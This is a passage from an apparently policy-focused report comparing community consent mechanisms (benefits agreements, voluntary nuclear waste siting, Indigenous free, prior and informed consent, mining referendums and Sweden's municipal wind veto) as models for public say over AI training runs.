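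The council approved the ice centre, but the developer never raised enough money, and the project had collapsed by 2021. The community got none of the benefits that depended on the rinks. In October 2025, the council approved a different plan for the building. The new developer had signed an agreement with more than 30 local organisations. The New York City Council's *Council Member Sanchez Delivers Promise to Kingsbridge Armory with a Yes Vote* (2025) values the agreement at $130 million.

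### What makes an agreement enforceable

An enforceable agreement specifies who owes each duty and who may sue to enforce it. In Los Angeles, coalition members could sue without waiting for the city to act. In Brooklyn, the mayor signed only as a witness, and the state agency in charge of the project treated the agreement as outside its responsibilities.

The duties also have to be measurable. The Los Angeles contract required AEG to "develop or cause to be developed" affordable homes, but did not define how much a developer had to pay to "cause" one. The city later capped the contribution at $40,000 per home, far below the cost of building it, and the coalition had little legal recourse. The wage goal was even weaker, because AEG could miss the 70% target without breaching the contract.

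The best remedies take effect without a lawsuit. Under the city's original agreement with AEG, the developer could not get building permits for more than 250 market-rate homes until at least 40 affordable ones existed. AEG therefore had a reason to finish the affordable homes even if nobody monitored it. Reporting duties depend on someone asking for the reports. AEG filed its first wage report the same day Marantz emailed its lawyer to request one.

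Finally, the duties must bind whoever owns the project next. The Brooklyn contract had no such clause, which makes it nearly impossible to hold the current owners responsible, according to City Limits. The Los Angeles contract had one, and a bankruptcy has tested it. Oceanwide Plaza, a later owner of part of the site, ran out of money with three towers unfinished. In March 2026, SAJE, one of the original coalition members, argued in a court filing, *Objection to Debtor's Plan* (2026), that the duties attach to the land, so a buyer must take them on. On 22 July, the court confirmed the plan to sell the property, according to the docket tracker ElevenFlo (2026), which does not record how the court dealt with SAJE's objection.

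### Contracts and promises for data centres

Most known agreements for data centres are contracts between a developer and a local government. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* calls these public agreements, as opposed to private agreements with community coalitions. A city can use its zoning power to get good terms, but residents then rely on the city to ask for what they want and to enforce the agreement.

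Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has one of the best-known public agreements, a 20-year contract worth $20 million to the city. Its noise rule is easy to check because the data centres may not exceed existing noise levels at nearby homes and parks, and testing takes place before and after they open. But Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* criticises the contract for often using flexible or ambiguous language instead of measurable standards.

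In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Google agreed to pay roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a year per building into a community fund, and the data centre company QTS agreed to pay up to $18 million over 18 to 20 years. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* notes that both companies also received 20-year exemptions from about 70% of their property tax. The payments are binding, but they overstate what the city gains because the public also gives up tax revenue.

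These contracts can be hard to find. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements and Why It Matters*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a search in the summer of 2026 that found seven besides Lancaster's. FAS could obtain some of them only through public records requests. Secrecy often begins before negotiations. Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits From a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order* reports that 25 of 31 Virginia communities with data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. It calls for 90 days' notice of any project, including the name of the company that will use the building.

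Company pledges are weaker than any of these contracts. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise local bills, and said it would not ask for local property tax cuts. No community is a party to that promise, so Microsoft can revise it alone. A town or utility could make it enforceable by writing the same terms into a contract.

### Bargaining over a training run

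A CBA works only if the community has leverage, the contract has identifiable parties, and the developer can give the benefits to particular groups. A training run meets these conditions poorly for the public as a whole, but somewhat better for a few groups.

The Los Angeles coalition could withhold its testimony and its promise not to sue, but neither would matter much to a company whose training run needs no permit. The groups with leverage are those that supply something the company needs: its researchers, the owners of data it wants to license, large customers such as governments, and the towns that host its data centres. Researchers and data owners would mostly bargain for themselves. A town can refuse a permit before a data centre is built, but afterwards the company can train one model after another there without asking the town again.

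One clause in the Los Angeles contract suggests a way to make that leverage last. AEG had to tell the coalition about prospective tenants, usually 45 days before signing a lease, and had to include reporting duties in every lease. A town could similarly require a data centre's owner to make its tenants announce any training run above a compute threshold. This would give people notice of each such run, though perhaps not much influence. AEG consulted the coalition as the contract required, but an AEG executive told Marantz that this did not affect the company's choice of tenants.

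It is also unclear who should sign such an agreement. A translators' association, a patients' group or a trade union could represent its own members, but no coalition could credibly represent everyone affected by a frontier model. A company could repeat the Atlantic Yards approach on a larger scale by choosing friendly organisations and presenting their signatures as public consent. Banning payments to signatories would help, as would a clause stating that they speak only for their members, but neither measure would represent the people left out.

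Companies could offer benefits such as paying for retraining, giving certain groups free access to a model or providing computing time for public research. Safety is harder to bargain over because testing a model more thoroughly before release would benefit everyone, including groups that gave up nothing in return. Each group would therefore be tempted to negotiate for its own benefits and leave safety to others. The Los Angeles coalition won housing, jobs and parks but few environmental measures, which fits this pattern, although the unions' priorities may explain it just as well. Offering compensation can also reduce support, as it did for a nuclear waste site.

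Signatories would also give up their objections before anyone knew what the model could do. They would need a clause that reopened the agreement if tests revealed abilities well beyond the company's forecast. The clause would be useless unless it let them delay the model's release, much as Los Angeles could withhold building permits.

Negotiating each run separately would be slow and expensive. The Kingsbridge talks took four months, and a large run might take only one. A standing agreement covering all of a company's large runs would be more practical. Saito and Truong see individual CBAs as a step towards general rules, and public bodies in Los Angeles and New York have since adopted living-wage and local hiring requirements of their own. For AI training, general rules would probably have to come first, because most of the public has nothing to withhold from a developer until a law makes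 large runs depend on some form of approval.

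## Nuclear waste siting with a right to withdraw

Several countries already look for a community willing to host their nuclear waste and make the project depend on local approval. Spent reactor fuel stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years, and the usual plan is to seal it in a geological repository, a network of tunnels and vaults deep underground. One community therefore hosts the waste from electricity that the whole country used.

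Waste agencies used to pick a site, announce it and then defend the choice against residents. This approach generally failed, according to *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a study of an abandoned Swiss project. Some agencies began asking communities to volunteer instead, and promised that they could withdraw.

### The steps of voluntary siting

A voluntary programme starts with an open invitation. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder Involvement in Swedish Nuclear Waste Management* (2007) reports that the waste company SKB wrote to every municipality in Sweden in the early 1990s. Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) opened its search in 2010, and 22 communities volunteered, according to Supko (2024), in *North American Member News November 2024*.

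Volunteers then need a way to check what the developer tells them. Swedish municipalities can pay for their own staff and advisers from a national fund to which the nuclear companies contribute. A presentation by Sjoberg (2024) shows that Östhammar, which eventually agreed to host the Swedish repository, has a unit of civil servants and a committee for the subject. Community funding does not always pay for advice. In the UK, each search area can receive up to £1 million a year, but *£8 million invested in Copeland communities through NWS GDF funding*, from the nuclear industry's trade association, NIA, describes grants for local jobs, the environment and wellbeing. Such grants may make the programme more popular, but they don't help anyone judge whether the rock is safe.

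Meanwhile the developer studies the site, first from existing geological records and later with deep boreholes. At some point the community makes a formal decision, usually through a council vote or a referendum. The UK requires a "test of public support", which could also be a consultation or an opinion poll (Cooper, 2026, *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?*).

Until that decision, the community has the right to withdraw at any stage without giving a reason. This lets a town agree to a study without agreeing to a repository. A volunteer town can wait for the study's results before it commits, whereas groups that sign a community benefits agreement usually give up their objections before they know how the project will turn out.

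If the community says yes, the project still needs a licence. The regulator can reject a site that the town wants, so local consent does not replace the safety review.

### Yucca Mountain

The United States chose Yucca Mountain, next to a former nuclear test site in Nevada, without asking for volunteers. A 1982 law had set up a comparison of several sites, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only this one. Nevada's governor could veto the choice, but Congress could override the veto by a simple majority in each house (PBS, 2002).

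Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham recommended Yucca Mountain in February 2002, after 12 years and $6.8 billion of study. LCV, an environmental group that opposed the project, reports in *Yucca Mountain* that a month earlier the government's own technical review board had called the basis for the department's safety estimates "weak to moderate". Nevada's governor objected to the site on 8 April. The House voted to override him in May and the Senate did the same on 9 July, as Physics Today's *Senate Approves Yucca Mountain, but Nevada Continues to Fight* (2002) reported. The override resolution became law two weeks later as US Congress' *Public Law 107-200* (2002).

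The department applied for a licence in 2008, four years later than planned. The Obama administration then stopped funding the project, and in late 2026 the mountain still holds no waste. Nevada's opposition was probably a major reason for this, but the governor's veto was not. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who became majority leader in 2007, worked for years to end the project. A state with less power in Washington might have a repository by now.

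The department has since started looking for volunteers. By July 2026, 28 states had responded to its request for information about hosting "nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses", which would combine waste storage and disposal with other nuclear projects. In *Principles for siting a nuclear waste repository*, a post on a nuclear workers' forum, Marlin (2026) expects decisions on possible locations by the end of the year. The states have only expressed interest, and the towns near any future site have not yet agreed to anything.

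### Where communities could refuse

The voluntary programmes have done better overall, though one of them has already failed once.

| Site | Who could refuse | Decision | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, US | Nevada's governor, unless Congress overrode him | Veto in April 2002; House 306 to 117 and Senate 60 to 39 to override it | No licence and no waste |
| Eurajoki, Finland | Municipal council | 20 to 7 in favour, January 2000 | Operating licence since October |
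| Östhammar, Sweden | Municipal council | 38 to 7 in favour with 3 abstentions, October 2020 | Under construction |
| Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, Canada | Each community | Both in favour, July and November 2024 | Federal review under way |
| West Cumbria, UK (2008–2013) | Borough and county councils | Copeland borough 6 to 1 in favour, county 7 to 3 against, January 2013 | Search ended in 2013 |
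| West Cumbria, UK (since 2021) | The local council and the community | No final decision yet | Waiting for a minister to choose areas for drilling |

Finland is the furthest ahead. Its waste company, Posiva, compared several places before proposing Olkiluoto, an island in Eurajoki that already had nuclear reactors. Eurajoki's council had to agree before the national government could approve the project in principle. Parliament ratified that approval in 2001 by 159 votes to 3. After that, the regulator and the government were responsible for safety decisions. The regulator began reviewing the operating licence in 2022, and the ministry extended the original 2023 deadline to June 2026. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the licence is the first in the world for a used fuel repository. Posiva still cannot start until the regulator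 has inspected the site.

Sweden found a site for its nuclear waste only after two communities had used their right to refuse. SKB first studied two northern municipalities, but residents voted against going further in Storuman in 1995 and in Malå in 1997. The company then concentrated on towns that already had nuclear facilities. It chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, in 2009 and applied for permission in 2011, according to NucNet's *Municipality approves repository plans, paving way for gov't go-ahead* (2020). Oskarshamn, which would host the plant that seals the fuel in canisters, agreed in June 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository*.

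Two years later, Östhammar's council voted not to use its veto, as the municipality announced in *Östhammars kommun säger ja till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle i Forsmark*. The UK government's *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility* reports that 82% of respondents in that year's local poll had supported the repository. Some councillors asked why the council would not wait for a review of an experiment on the repository's materials, according to *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* by MKG, a Swedish environmental organisation. Sweden is now building the repository, according to TerraDaily.

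By 2024, two pairs of communities remained in Canada's siting process. Ignace, a small township in northwestern Ontario, agreed in July after about 77% of voters supported the project. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation gave a more limited agreement in November, which NWMO's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation announced its willingness to move forward* (2024) describes as support for going on to the next phase. Ten days later, NWMO chose these two communities (*The Nuclear Waste Management Organization selects site for Canada's deep geological repository*, 2024).

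The rival site was in South Bruce, in southern Ontario, where a referendum had narrowly favoured the repository. But the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose agreement was also needed, had not decided (Sarnia News Today, *NWMO selects Ignace and Wabigoon Lake as hosts for repository*, 2024). The selection took 14 years (World Nuclear News, *Canada selects location for used nuclear fuel repository*) and did not end the dispute. Environmental organisations opposed the project (Awesome Capital, *Northwestern Ontario communities chosen for Canada's nuclear waste storage site*, 2024). The federal review began in January 2026 with an initial project description (Nuclear News, 2026).

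### Cumbria's refusal and the second British search

Most of Britain's hazardous nuclear waste is at Sellafield, on the coast of west Cumbria. The borough councils of Copeland and Allerdale volunteered for the first search for a site, and Cumbria County Council also took part. After about four years on the first three stages, they had to decide whether to begin geological studies, according to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrian councils to explore radwaste options*. Under a 2011 rule, which the UK government (2013) restated after the councils voted, the search could continue only if both borough and county agreed.

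The county refused, overriding Copeland's approval (Reece, 2013, *Cumbria rejects nuclear waste disposal facility*). The county's leader, Eddie Martin, gave doubts about the local geology as the main reason, according to TheBusinessDesk's *Cumbria rejects nuclear store plan*. Councillors also worried about the image of the Lake District.

The councillors may not have spoken for most residents. According to World Nuclear News' *Cumbrians back repository site search*, Ipsos MORI had polled 3,000 Cumbrians by telephone the year before about joining the search, without any commitment to host a repository. *Cumbria nuclear store decision upheld on appeal* (Blake, 2013) puts support at 53%. A right to refuse belongs to whoever can cast the decisive vote, which in Cumbria was a cabinet of ten councillors.

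The government then designed a new search, which still requires both a suitable site and a willing community, according to the Mid Copeland GDF Community Partnership's *Finding a suitable site*. Five areas joined at different times, and only the two in Copeland remain. nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026) attributes the loss of the other three to local pushback, although the developer, Nuclear Waste Services, cited geology when it dropped Allerdale. East Lincolnshire was the latest to leave, in 2025, after the county council withdrew. By then the developer had granted more than £2 million to local projects there, according to SpentFuel (2025), and it described the money as a lasting legacy for the area.

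Progress in Cumbria is now slow. Nuclear Waste Services advised the government in May 2026 on where to drill, but the minister had not announced a decision by late November, Cooper reports. David Moore, a local councillor, fears that people will get frustrated and "walk away from the process". *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks* (Cavanagh, 2026) reports that environmental groups had already left the South Copeland partnership in July. A right to withdraw evidently puts some pressure on the authorities to keep their promises, but it has not made them act faster.

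### The Swiss compensation survey

Most communities that volunteer receive money, and a well-known Swiss survey suggests that offering it can reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village in the canton of Nidwalden. The waste company Nagra wanted to put a repository for less radioactive waste in nearby Mount Wellenberg.

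Interviewers first asked whether people would accept the repository in their community, and 50.8% said yes. They then asked the same people again, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay each resident $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year, depending on the interview. Support fell to 24.6%. Anyone who refused then heard a higher offer, up to $8,700, and only one person changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the study, also reports a second survey, in which support among 206 residents fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

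Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explain the drop as motivation crowding-out, in which a payment weakens people's sense of civic duty. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a resident accepts the repository if

m + D(m) > C

where m is the value of the payment, D is the resident's sense of duty to help solve a national problem, and C is the harm the resident expects. If D stays the same, a payment can only increase support. But if people stop seeing the repository as a duty once somebody offers to pay for it, D may fall by more than m adds.

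Frey and Oberholzer-Gee considered two other explanations. People might have taken a generous offer as a sign of danger, but only about 6% saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk. They might also have been holding out for more money, but then the higher offers should have persuaded some of them to accept.

The drop is probably too large to be due to chance. But everyone heard the question first without an offer of money, so the survey can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of being asked twice. The offers were also hypothetical. The amount made no difference, which is odd because even in the crowding-out model a larger payment should persuade a few more people. Perhaps many residents would not sell their consent at any price, or did not take the sums seriously.

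Wolfenschiessen's actual votes are the best reason for caution about the survey. In 1995, 55.3% of the village's voters approved the repository, knowing that the village was due to receive compensation. In 2002, 55.6% approved a revised project, again with compensation. The survey may therefore reflect reactions to a sudden offer of cash more than reactions to a package that a community has had years to discuss. Later experiments on payments have also produced mixed results, and in some of them rewards increased blood donation.

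How the money is paid may matter too. In a later Swiss survey, 71% accepted a reward for the host region as long as it was not excessive, according to gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*. Before SKB chose between Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the Swedish nuclear industry promised up to 2 billion kronor for development in the two towns, with about three-quarters for the one that did not get the repository, so the money was not simply a payment for saying yes.

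### Why the Nordic towns agreed

Eurajoki and Östhammar differ from most towns in ways that have little to do with the siting process. Both had hosted nuclear power stations for decades. Many residents worked in the industry or knew people who did, and spent fuel was already stored temporarily nearby. The Swedish municipalities without reactors refused even though they had the same rights. In Britain, too, the only areas still under consideration are next to Sellafield.

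Trust probably mattered as well. Finns generally think highly of their nuclear regulator, and Posiva's chief executive named a stable society as one of the conditions for the licence. In Nidwalden, by contrast, trust was the most common subject in letters to local newspapers about the repository, and residents said disagreements among experts made them feel insecure. A siting process can earn some trust over time, but this is hard where people already distrust the government.

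These programmes also moved slowly. Finland has worked on its repository for more than 40 years, and Sweden took almost three decades to get from SKB's letter to Östhammar's vote. Residents could follow the studies, question the engineers and elect several new councils before committing. AI companies plan a training run in months, so the public would have to learn about it much faster.

Canada offers the best evidence that voluntary siting can work without a local nuclear industry. Ignace, which has no nuclear power station, agreed by a wide margin to host a nuclear waste repository. South Bruce, which is close to one of the world's largest nuclear power stations, was almost evenly split. But this is a single case, and the Canadian repository does not yet have a licence.

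### Consent for neighbours and later generations

When a town volunteers, it exposes its neighbours to some of the same risks, traffic and loss of reputation. Those neighbours may want a say too, as they did at Mount Wellenberg. In 1985 the cantonal government invited Nagra to explore the mountain without consulting the cantonal parliament or the public. In response, opponents won the whole canton the right to vote. In 1995, 52% of the canton's voters rejected the repository that Wolfenschiessen had accepted.

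Opposition was strongest in the communities next to the site. Residents of Dallenwil expected noise and traffic from the construction, but Nagra had barely involved them and had offered them no compensation. Nagra later extended the payments to the whole canton and to Engelberg, a neighbouring resort in another canton that had no vote. It also promised to monitor the waste and keep it retrievable, and at first asked only for permission to dig an exploratory tunnel. In 2002, 57.5% of the canton's voters still rejected the project, as did 62.9% of those in Dallenwil. *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* reports that only 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 switched to yes.

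Giving the neighbours a vote, as Nidwalden did, is one reply to their objection, but a larger electorate can outvote the people who live closest. Switzerland has since abolished the cantonal veto, so the people near a site can no longer stop a project by themselves. Parliament makes the final decision, subject to a national referendum if enough citizens demand one. Nagra now plans to build at Nördlich Lägern, near Zurich. Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* reports that two-thirds of Swiss respondents to a survey Nagra commissioned would accept a repository.

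Requiring every affected community to agree would protect them all, as the rule in Cumbria was meant to, but it makes agreement much less likely. If n bodies decide independently and each agrees with probability p, the chance that all agree is pⁿ. For ten bodies that each have a 90% chance of agreeing, this is about 35%. Real communities influence one another, so the figure is only illustrative, but a rule like this could hardly work for a model that affects people in nearly every country.

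A volunteer town also decides for people who are not yet born. Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s, and almost nobody who lives in Eurajoki then will have had a say in the council's vote.

Supporters of disposal reply that the waste already exists, and that if today's adults leave it on the surface, their descendants will have to guard it without having agreed to it either. The public seems to accept this argument. The Swiss government's *Survey into attitudes to radioactive waste* reports that in 2008, 97% of Swiss respondents wanted a solution now and did not want to leave the problem to coming generations. But they disagreed about what to do. Only 46% thought deep repositories were the best long-term solution, and 77% believed that no safe solution existed.

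Another reply is to keep the decision reversible. Engineers can design a repository so that later generations can recover the waste, at least until the tunnels are sealed. Finland's licence requires Posiva to submit a new safety assessment within ten years and further ones during operation. These measures give later generations better information and some choice, though reversing the decision could be very expensive.

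The argument that existing waste must be stored somewhere does not apply to AI training, because a company that decides against a training run leaves no hazard behind. Reversibility is more relevant, because a company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers but cannot recall one that it has published for anyone to copy. People who were not consulted before training would therefore have more protection if the company kept control of the model.

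### What gave communities influence

The power to refuse has the clearest record of changing decisions. In Cumbria, the next stage of the search was ready to begin, both boroughs wanted it, and the government was "disappointed" by the county's vote against it, according to the BBC's *Cumbria nuclear project rejected by councillors*. Without that vote, the geological studies would almost certainly have gone ahead. Refusals can also improve a project, as at Wellenberg, where Nagra added retrievability and the exploratory stage after losing the first vote.

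The effect of independent expertise is harder to trace. Nidwalden appointed experts with differing views to advise it on the second proposal, and they criticised Nagra for offering only one site. Opponents repeated this criticism in their campaign, but so few people changed their vote that the experts probably did not decide the result. The experts did show residents a weakness in the proposal that Nagra had little reason to point out.

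A right to refuse is safest when the developer has another site available. According to KASAM's *Nuclear Waste State-of-the-Art Report 2004* (2004), Sweden's government can override a municipality's veto under certain conditions, but not if another municipality would probably accept the repository. The veto is therefore weakest when only one suitable site is left. Nevada was in that position from 1987, and West Cumbria may be approaching it, because Britain would have no candidate if the area withdrew. The lack of alternatives gives residents a great deal of bargaining power for now, but also gives a future government a reason to change the rules.

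Nidwalden residents who answered a survey in 2007 wanted a fair process to include alternative sites, early information, a chance to take part and money for independent experts. If there is only one possible site, a town can only accept or block the whole project, but if there are several, it can also ask why the developer prefers one over the others.

If a town refuses a data centre, the company can train the same model elsewhere and the model will affect the same people, so another location is not a real alternative for AI training. The useful alternatives are different plans, such as a smaller model, a later start or stricter limits on its release. A right to refuse would be easier to defend politically if the company had to present several such plans, because the public could then reject one without ending the company's research.

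Early notice, paid independent advisers and staged decisions do not require several sites. Nagra's second proposal included criteria for abandoning the project if the exploratory tunnel revealed unsuitable rock. Before a training run begins, a developer could similarly publish the test results that would make it stop, and pay for outside experts to check for those results at fixed points during the run.

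## Indigenous consent, local referendums and municipal vetoes

Towns that volunteer to host nuclear waste can refuse it because a government or a waste company has promised them that right. Indigenous peoples base their claim to refuse a mine or an oil well on their own authority over land, which is often older than the state that issues the permits. Other communities have voted on mines without clear legal power to stop them, and Swedish municipalities can block wind farms under national environmental law. Each of these forms of refusal has stopped projects, but governments can override some more easily than others.

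### What free, prior and informed consent requires

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is the standard in international law for decisions affecting Indigenous peoples and their lands. It appears in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, explains what each word requires.

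Consent is free if nobody has threatened, pressured or manipulated the community, and if the community chooses its own representatives and helps design the consultation, including the timetable. It is prior if talks begin while the developer is still working out the concept, and if people have time to decide in their own way. It is informed if people get an accurate account, in a language they understand, of the project's size, pace, purpose and possible harms, and of whether it could be reversed. They also need enough money to assess technical claims without losing their independence.

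The consent is an explicit agreement, usually in writing. The people give it as a group, so a company cannot collect it from individuals one at a time. It must cover each phase of a project, so a community that agrees to exploratory drilling, for example, has not agreed to an oil field. The parties should also agree on when to review and renew it. Clicking to accept an AI company's terms of service would meet almost none of these requirements.

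### A duty to consult and a power to refuse

The main binding treaty on Indigenous consent is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. The ILO adopted it in 1989, and about two dozen countries have ratified it. Their governments must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith and try to reach agreement, but in most cases they may go ahead without it. The convention does require consent before a government relocates people, but the government can override a refusal through a legal procedure in which they have a chance to be represented.

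The UN Declaration uses stronger language but is not a treaty. It rules out relocating Indigenous peoples without their consent, and calls on states to prevent the storage of hazardous materials on their land without it. For other projects, states must consult "in order to obtain" consent, and lawyers disagree about what follows if they don't obtain it. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples thinks that arguing over whether this amounts to a "veto" undermines the idea of consent. In its view, a state that proceeds after a refusal enters a "legal grey area" and has to justify its decision, possibly in court.

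Courts have mostly settled on a sliding scale, in which a people's rights grow with the harm it faces. Canada's version comes from a dispute over logging on Haida Gwaii, islands off the Pacific coast. The Haida had claimed title to the islands for more than a century, but no court had confirmed it. British Columbia licensed a forestry firm to cut trees there in 1961, and later renewed the licence and let Weyerhaeuser take it over, despite the Haida's objections.

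In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Crown (the state) should have consulted the Haida before acting. If a claim is weak and the likely harm is small, the Crown may only need to give notice, share information and discuss concerns. If the claim is strong and the harm serious, the Indigenous group may be entitled to make submissions, take part formally in the decision and receive written reasons, and the Crown may have to change its plan. The ruling gives no veto to a group that has not yet proved its claim. Of the five powers, the Haida gained the first three and some ability to bargain.

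In 2014 the same court decided that once a people has proved its title to land, others need its consent to use that land, unless the government can meet a strict test. British Columbia recognised Haida title in 2024, twenty years after the ruling on consultation. Until then, the Haida could not legally refuse logging, which is a serious weakness of a right that depends on proof.

The leading Latin American case concerns the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Ecuador had let a private company explore for oil on their territory from the late 1990s without consulting them, and the company had buried explosives there for seismic tests. In *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Ecuador had violated their rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. *The Duty to Consult in the Inter-American System* (Brunner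 and Quintana, 2012) notes that the Court recognised for the first time that the violated rights belonged to the people collectively. The Court ordered Ecuador to pay compensation and to consult Sarayaku before any future project. The residents had already stopped the exploration years before the judgment by resisting it on their territory.

### How often consultation changes the outcome

There seems to be no reliable international count of how often these consultations end in refusal or changed terms. A count of agreements would also be hard to interpret, because a community may sign an agreement for a project it doesn't want. Under Peru's 2011 consultation law, for example, an agreement is binding, but if talks fail, the state decides. A community that expects the state to approve the project anyway has a good reason to settle for compensation.

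Two Canadian pipelines show that a project's fate after a failed consultation can depend on politics. In 2016 a federal court cancelled the approval of Northern Gateway because the government had not consulted First Nations properly. A new government, which had opposed the pipeline, then rejected it. In 2018 the same court cancelled the approval of the Trans Mountain expansion, partly for the same reason. The government, which had just bought that pipeline, consulted again, added some measures to address First Nations' concerns and approved the expansion a second time. The expansion began carrying oil in 2024.

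Taking part in a consultation can even weaken a people's position. Norway's Supreme Court upheld an order for a Sami herder, Jovsset Ánte Sara, to reduce his reindeer herd. The court cited the Sami Parliament's participation in support of its ruling, although the parliament had not consented. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples worries that such reasoning will discourage people from participating. An AI company could similarly present people's attendance at a consultation as evidence of approval.

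On this evidence, a duty to consult often delays projects and sometimes improves their terms. Projects stop mainly when a court enforces the duty and the government has lost interest, or when people resist in other ways.

### Votes on mines

Tambogrande, a farming town in northern Peru, held one of the first local votes on a mine. The Canadian company Manhattan Minerals wanted to dig an open pit partly beneath the town, which would have displaced thousands of people. The municipality organised a vote on 2 June 2002. Turnout was about 73%, and roughly 94% of voters rejected mining. The national government replied that the vote had no legal force.

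The mine still failed in December 2003, when a state company ended Manhattan's option on the deposit because the firm had not met the financial and technical conditions. The vote probably made it harder for Manhattan to find a partner with enough money, but a small company might have struggled to find one anyway, so the case is only moderate evidence that the vote influenced the outcome.

The evidence from Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, is better. On 23 March 2003, 81% of voters there opposed Meridian Gold's plan to mine gold near the town using cyanide. This vote was not binding either, but within weeks the province banned open-pit metal mining and the use of cyanide in it. Argentina's provinces own their minerals, so the voters had persuaded the authority that could refuse the mine. In December 2021 the provincial legislature opened part of Chubut to mining, but it repealed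 the law within a week after large protests, and the gold near Esquel remains unmined.

Both votes are famous because the mines never opened. Other votes had less effect. In 2005 most villages in Sipacapa, Guatemala, voted against the Marlin gold mine, but it began production that year and operated until 2017.

Such votes had a firmer legal basis in Colombia until 2018. In 2017 about 98% of voters in Cajamarca opposed a huge gold project owned by AngloGold Ashanti, and the company suspended its work. Voters in Cumaral rejected oil exploration by a similar margin. The oil company Mansarovar challenged the Cumaral vote, and in October 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that municipal votes cannot block oil and mineral extraction. The court reasoned that these resources belong to the state, so the nation and the municipality must decide together. It asked Congress to create another way for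 residents to take part. The ruling left Indigenous peoples' separate consultation rights in place. The court had earlier required their consent for projects that would displace them, store toxic waste on their land or threaten their existence. An Indigenous village and a non-Indigenous one nearby can therefore have different rights over the same mine.

### Sweden's municipal veto over wind farms

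Sweden gives its municipalities a much stronger power. A developer that wants to build a wind farm consults the public, writes an environmental impact assessment and applies to a regional permit authority. Under the Environmental Code, the authority can grant the permit only if the host municipality has approved the project, unless the national government has itself allowed it. Swedes call this the municipal veto, but it is strictly a consent requirement, because a council can also block a project by never answering.

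According to Axelsson, Marzelius and Pakkala (2025), a municipality can refuse or withdraw approval at any time during the process, even while an appeal is under way. A developer may therefore spend years on studies and then lose the project after a local election.

*Kommunala vetot landbaserad vindkraft* (Westander and Kaufmann, 2026), written for the wind industry's association, Green Power Sweden, counts municipal decisions on onshore wind farms. The table also includes figures for early 2026 from Jordbruksaktuellt's *7 av 10 vindkraftsprojekt stoppade*, which reports on the association's latest survey.

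| Year | Projects stopped, all stages | Turbines stopped, all stages | Formal applications refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 79% | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| 2022 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 74% | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| 2023 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 66% | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| 2024 | 17 of 27 (63%) | 57% | 12 of 22 (55%) |
| 2025 | 43 of 46 (93%) | 98% | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| First half of 2026 | 16 of 23 (70%) | Not given | Not given |

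Most of the difference between the columns comes from projects that developers dropped before applying, after the council's majority had made its opposition clear. The count of these projects is probably incomplete, because developers can drop a plan without telling anyone.

Some of the stopped turbines would never have received a permit anyway. Municipalities stopped 1,548 turbines after an application between 2014 and 2023, and Svensk Vindenergi (2024), an earlier industry report, estimated that 975 of them (63%) would otherwise have received a permit. Those 975 turbines would have produced about 19 terawatt-hours a year. The projects that municipalities stopped in early 2026 would have produced 11 terawatt-hours a year, roughly the electricity use of the province of Skåne. The industry has an interest in a high estimate, but even if the true figure were half as large, the veto would have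 had more measurable influence than any comment process.

Councils seem to respond to payment, unlike the Swiss villagers whose support fell when interviewers offered them money. In September 2024 the government promised municipalities a sum equal to the property tax on their wind farms. Municipalities approved 29% of projects earlier that year and 50% after the promise. The government paid nothing in 2025, and refusals reached a record high. But municipalities decided on only 27 projects in 2024, so a few councils could account for the increase in approvals.

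The state has since begun to pay municipalities that have wind farms. Eksjö, in southern Sweden, will receive about 2.8 million kronor for 2026 for a 21-turbine wind farm, according to the farm's owner, Vattenfall. In June 2026, parliament also passed a law that gives neighbours a share of a wind farm's revenue (Riksdagen, *Vindkraft i kommuner*, 2026). Since 1 July, owners of homes within nine turbine heights of a turbine have been entitled to payments, with larger payments for closer homes. For 240-metre turbines like those near Eksjö, that distance is about 2.2 kilometres.

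Lakso (2026), in *med anledning av prop. 2025/26:239 Vindkraft i kommuner*, a Green Party motion, objected that tenants and people in blocks of flats could lose out under the law. Lakso also called for firmer payments to municipalities and for a reform that a government inquiry had proposed in 2021, which would let municipalities keep the right to refuse but require them to make a binding decision early. Parliament rejected the motion, so a council can still change its mind at the last moment.

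### Local costs and wider benefits

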